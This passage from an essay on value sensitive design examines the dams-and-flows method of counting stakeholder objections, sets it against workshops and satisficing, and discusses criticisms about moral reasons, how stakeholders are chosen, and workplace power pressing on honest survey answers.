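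This version has no survey percentages, but it lets the group fix a requirement immediately. If someone objects to a chatbot that stores conversations, the developers might offer to delete them after a day and ask whether that is enough. With a survey, the designers would have learned of the objection but had to guess at the remedy.

A survey lets people object in private, whereas in a workshop they have to object in front of the team that wants to build the product. A confident participant may therefore block a requirement that most people want, and a shy one may let through something she strongly opposes. The original method protects small minorities by giving their objections a fixed weight, which a discussion doesn't guarantee. Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't fully deal with conflicts between values or with power hierarchies among participants.

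They also propose a test in which an independent designer would write a chatbot script from the same brief without the framework. The chatbot's intended users would then rate how well that script and the workshop's script reflect the intended values and the users' own. This would fairly test the framework as a whole, but to learn whether discussion works better than counting, researchers would have to run the same activity once with each.

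*Human Connection as the Design Goal* (Verwijs, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, addressed a problem close to CodeCOOP's but used a different kind of threshold. It studied reputation and recognition on Alkemio, a platform where people from different organisations work together. In nine interviews and a focus group, participants were sceptical of activity counts and automated recognition, and privacy and autonomy mattered most to them. Privacy conflicted with the visibility that a reputation requires. Verwijs settled conflicts between values by satisficing, which means accepting a design that is good enough on each value rather than seeking the best on any one, and set a high minimum for privacy.

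That minimum concerns how well a design serves a value, whereas a dam threshold concerns how many people object, so a design can meet one and fail the other. Verwijs recommends making contributions visible by default and letting people opt out. A designer might judge that this protects privacy well enough, but a tenth of the users might still strongly object.

### Preferences and moral reasons

Manders-Huits objects to value sensitive design because finding out what stakeholders want doesn't establish what they ought to want. Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) report in *Design Patterns for the Common Good* that Manders-Huits argues the approach can't distinguish "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims".

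The objection applies to value sensitive design in general, but especially to dams and flows, because the method counts objectors whatever their reasons. The heart patients had very different reasons for disliking the tattoos. A Jewish patient thought immediately of concentration camps, another patient associated tattoos with drunks, and a third found the design too busy. Counting all three equally makes sense when judging whether patients would accept a tattoo, since each might refuse it. But the first reason matters far more than the third when judging whether it would be wrong to ask patients to have one.

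Counting objections can also lead designers to reject a fair rule. Suppose a company proposes that engineers must credit colleagues whose code they reuse, and 12 in 100 strongly object because they want to pass the code off as their own. With a dam threshold of 10 per cent, the designers would drop the rule.

One reply draws on Friedman and colleagues' advice to identify a project's explicitly supported values at the outset. A company committed to fair credit could make the rule a requirement for every design and survey employees only about how to carry it out. But this reply depends on the project adopting good values, and a company could commit just as explicitly to ranking engineers by output.

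Conwill and colleagues started instead from an established ethical tradition, Catholic Social Teaching, the part of Catholic doctrine that deals with human dignity and the common good. They identified seven design patterns for social media that uphold its principles and interviewed 24 researchers and practitioners about the patterns. This gives designers a standard that doesn't depend on what users want. In a large corporation, though, employees will disagree about which tradition to follow, and an employer that picked one would still need to know how many employees strongly objected.

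### Who gets counted

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* that value sensitive design defines stakeholders too broadly to give designers enough guidance, and that researchers end up deciding for themselves which stakeholders are important.

They imagine software that judges use in sentencing to predict whether a convicted defendant will reoffend. The owner of a for-profit prison would earn more if the software predicted too many new crimes. Because the software affects the owner, the owner counts as a stakeholder, although most people would not want the owner's financial interest to shape the design. They then imagine a legislator elected by the people of Earth who lives light years away, where nothing that happens on Earth can affect them. This legislator has the authority to decide whether courts may use the software, but isn't a stakeholder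 under the definition.

Ajmani and colleagues suggest that designers should value the views of those to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation, which excludes the prison owner. Their case for including the legislator is weaker, because an election gives her authority over the system but doesn't necessarily mean that the system owes her anything. The example also works only if value sensitive design limits designers to valuing stakeholders' views. In practice, designers can consult a legislator about the law without calling her a stakeholder.

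Friedman and colleagues do ask designers to justify whom they include and whom they leave out. Their rule of thumb is to list as many indirectly affected groups as possible, then give priority to those who are strongly affected, particularly where there is a moral issue, and to large groups who are somewhat affected. They also want researchers to describe their own backgrounds, as Borning and Muller suggested in 2012. For CodeCOOP, that would include saying that Jancke worked for the company whose employees the team was consulting. Such openness helps readers judge a selection, but it doesn't settle whom to select. The rule of thumb doesn't settle it either, because the prison owner is also strongly affected.

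Ajmani and colleagues criticise the general definition, but the choice of stakeholders can also decide the result of a dams-and-flows survey. Suppose 10 of 100 engineers strongly object to an option that lets managers see how often colleagues use their code. At a threshold of 10 per cent, the designers remove the option. If they also survey 25 managers and none of them objects, the share falls to 8 per cent and the designers keep the option, even though the same 10 engineers still strongly object.

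### Objecting to a manager's plan

Even a well-chosen group may not answer honestly. If 12 of 100 engineers strongly object to a feature their manager wants, but four of them tick "no opinion" to be safe, the survey records only 8 per cent as strongly objecting. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the feature passes. A larger survey wouldn't correct this error, because the employees with the most to fear from a manager are the most likely to hide an objection.

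Friedman and colleagues advise making participation as free of risk as possible. A company could have outside researchers hold the answers and show management only the totals, with no separate figures for small teams. Employees could then answer honestly with less risk, but if the survey is fully anonymous, the researchers can't go back to the objectors and ask what would change their minds. Management could also still decide which options to put in the survey. If the survey asks only how prominently the site should display contribution counts, employees can't reject the use of those counts in annual reviews.

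Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, concede much of this criticism. Their list of challenges came out of a week-long meeting of 41 researchers in the Netherlands. It includes power, value tensions and the use of the approach in industry, which the CodeCOOP team had tried nine years before the meeting. Borning and four others, who wrote the part on power, admit that value sensitive design had not directly addressed the issue. Researchers on many projects had assumed that their own practices, or an organisation's policies, would lead people to do the right thing.

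Borning and his co-authors add that researchers also hold power, since they decide whom to hear, in what order and how. They recommend ways for people in different positions to give feedback, and want researchers to recognise when forces outside the team make a desired change impossible. Otherwise they mostly ask questions, such as which theories of power the approach should adopt and how designers can identify power relationships during a project.

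In another part of the list, Friedman and the philosopher Pieter Vermaas call for collecting failed projects as well as successful ones. Failures would be particularly useful for judging whether employees object freely. If employees at a company raised almost no strong objections to a feature in a survey but then avoided it after its release, researchers could ask them privately what they had left out of their answers.
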